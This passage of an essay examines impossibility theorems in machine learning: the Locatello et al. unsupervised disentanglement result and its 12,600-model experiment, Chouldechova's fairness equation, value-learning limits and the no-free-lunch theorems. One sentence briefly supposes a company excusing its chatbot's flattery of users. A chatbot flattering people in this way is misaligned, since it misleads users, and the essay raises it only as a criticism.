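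The theorem about unsupervised disentanglement resembles the theorem about values in most respects. It covers every unsupervised method, its main premise is that the learner has no labels, and it rules out a goal that researchers openly pursued. Approximation doesn't help, because a representation that separated factors a and b almost perfectly would still mix c and d almost completely. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the limit holds even with infinite data, so the problem is missing information rather than too few examples.

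Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this theorem still allows a method to succeed if the data has structure that suits it. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have such structure. Perhaps networks tend to learn size and color rather than strange mixtures of the two, just as they tend to learn simple patterns rather than random ones. But a network that learned the mixtures would reproduce the images equally well, so ordinary training would not reveal the mistake. If this problem matters in practice, results should vary a great deal between training runs, and nobody should be able to identify the good runs without labels.

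The experiment covered six methods and seven data sets, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting, or 12,600 models in total. The researchers scored the models using the true factors, which the methods had not seen. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, leaving 41 percent to the random starting point. Differences in starting point were often large enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

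Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model reproduced its images, were little help in finding good models. The researchers also used labels on one data set to choose a setting, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. With the same data set and measure of disentanglement, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 percent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent when the measure also changed, which is barely better than picking at random.

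These results support the idea that a theorem holds when ordinary tests can't expose a wrong assumption, but the support is limited. The images were simple, the researchers fixed six settings per method in advance, and better methods might be more consistent. If a later method recovered the true factors without labels on many varied data sets, and did so consistently across runs, this theorem would look much more like the no-free-lunch theorems. The outcome was also known long before anyone compared these columns, so the test isn't blind.

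The column about the goal also needs a caveat. Researchers wanted disentangled representations partly because they expected them to reduce the number of examples needed for later learning. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this in their models. If the benefit doesn't exist, the theorem rules out something that people asked for but may not need. Long makes a similar argument about equal false positive rates.

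### Are the theorems that held trivial?

A sceptic could say that the theorems that held did so because they prove almost nothing. Chouldechova's equation rearranges the definitions of four rates. Armstrong and Mindermann call their first proof trivial. Locatello and colleagues introduce their theorem with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly", and note that specialists in related fields already knew similar results.

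Short proofs have an advantage because they usually have few premises, which leaves fewer ways for a real system to fall outside the theorem. Minsky and Papert had to assume a particular kind of detector, and the robustness theorems depend on facts about the distribution of photographs. Chouldechova had to assume only two groups with different base rates and a tool that makes mistakes.

But triviality can't be the whole explanation, because one of the overread results is trivial too. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues showed that a version of the no-free-lunch theorem amounts to the observation that any guess about an unseen example's label is wrong half the time if both labels are equally likely.

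An easy proof can also tell people something they had missed. ProPublica or Northpointe could have done the simple arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute beforehand. The objection to easy proofs is stronger when the theorem is about inferring people's values from their choices, because a modest assumption, such as that people choose what they like more often than not, rules out the most extreme alternatives. The theorem doesn't help with the harder question of which particular choices are mistakes.

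### Binding theorems that people also overread

The two groups overlap, because a theorem can hold in practice and still be overread. "Fairness is impossible" is an overreading of a result that does constrain real tools. Amsterdam could have equalized false positive shares without contradicting any theorem, and Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. "Values cannot be learned" leaves out the condition that the learner has only behaviour and makes no assumptions about it. "Attributions are meaningless" is an overreading because SHAP does divide one person's difference from the average among the features.

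These overreadings can do harm. Someone who thinks fairness is impossible has no reason to reduce a disparity, even when a more accurate model could reduce it without contradicting the theorem. A company that blames its chatbot's flattery on the impossibility of learning values has an excuse for ignoring its own testers.

The overread theorems also have narrower readings that hold. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses his theorems to ask what justifies ordinary practice, and rejects the idea that they recommend giving every problem equal weight. Developers usually test several algorithms on data held back from training and keep the best. Wolpert shows that, without some assumption about the problems, they would have no formal reason to prefer this to keeping the worst. Observing that real problems don't all have equal weight doesn't provide that reason,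 because it doesn't show that the weights favor the algorithm someone uses.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules chosen by the developer. The developer's assumption lies in the choice of rules, and relative to that choice, keeping the algorithm that did best is provably more sensible than keeping the one that did worst. They accept a weaker form of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which every algorithm that uses data alone fails on some problem that another such algorithm can solve.

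This weaker theorem constrains every learning machine, including the largest language models, but it rarely hinders anyone. It matters when a developer moves a model to a new setting where the old assumptions may fail, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Wolpert and Macready warned in 1997 against generalizing from an algorithm's success on a few sample problems.
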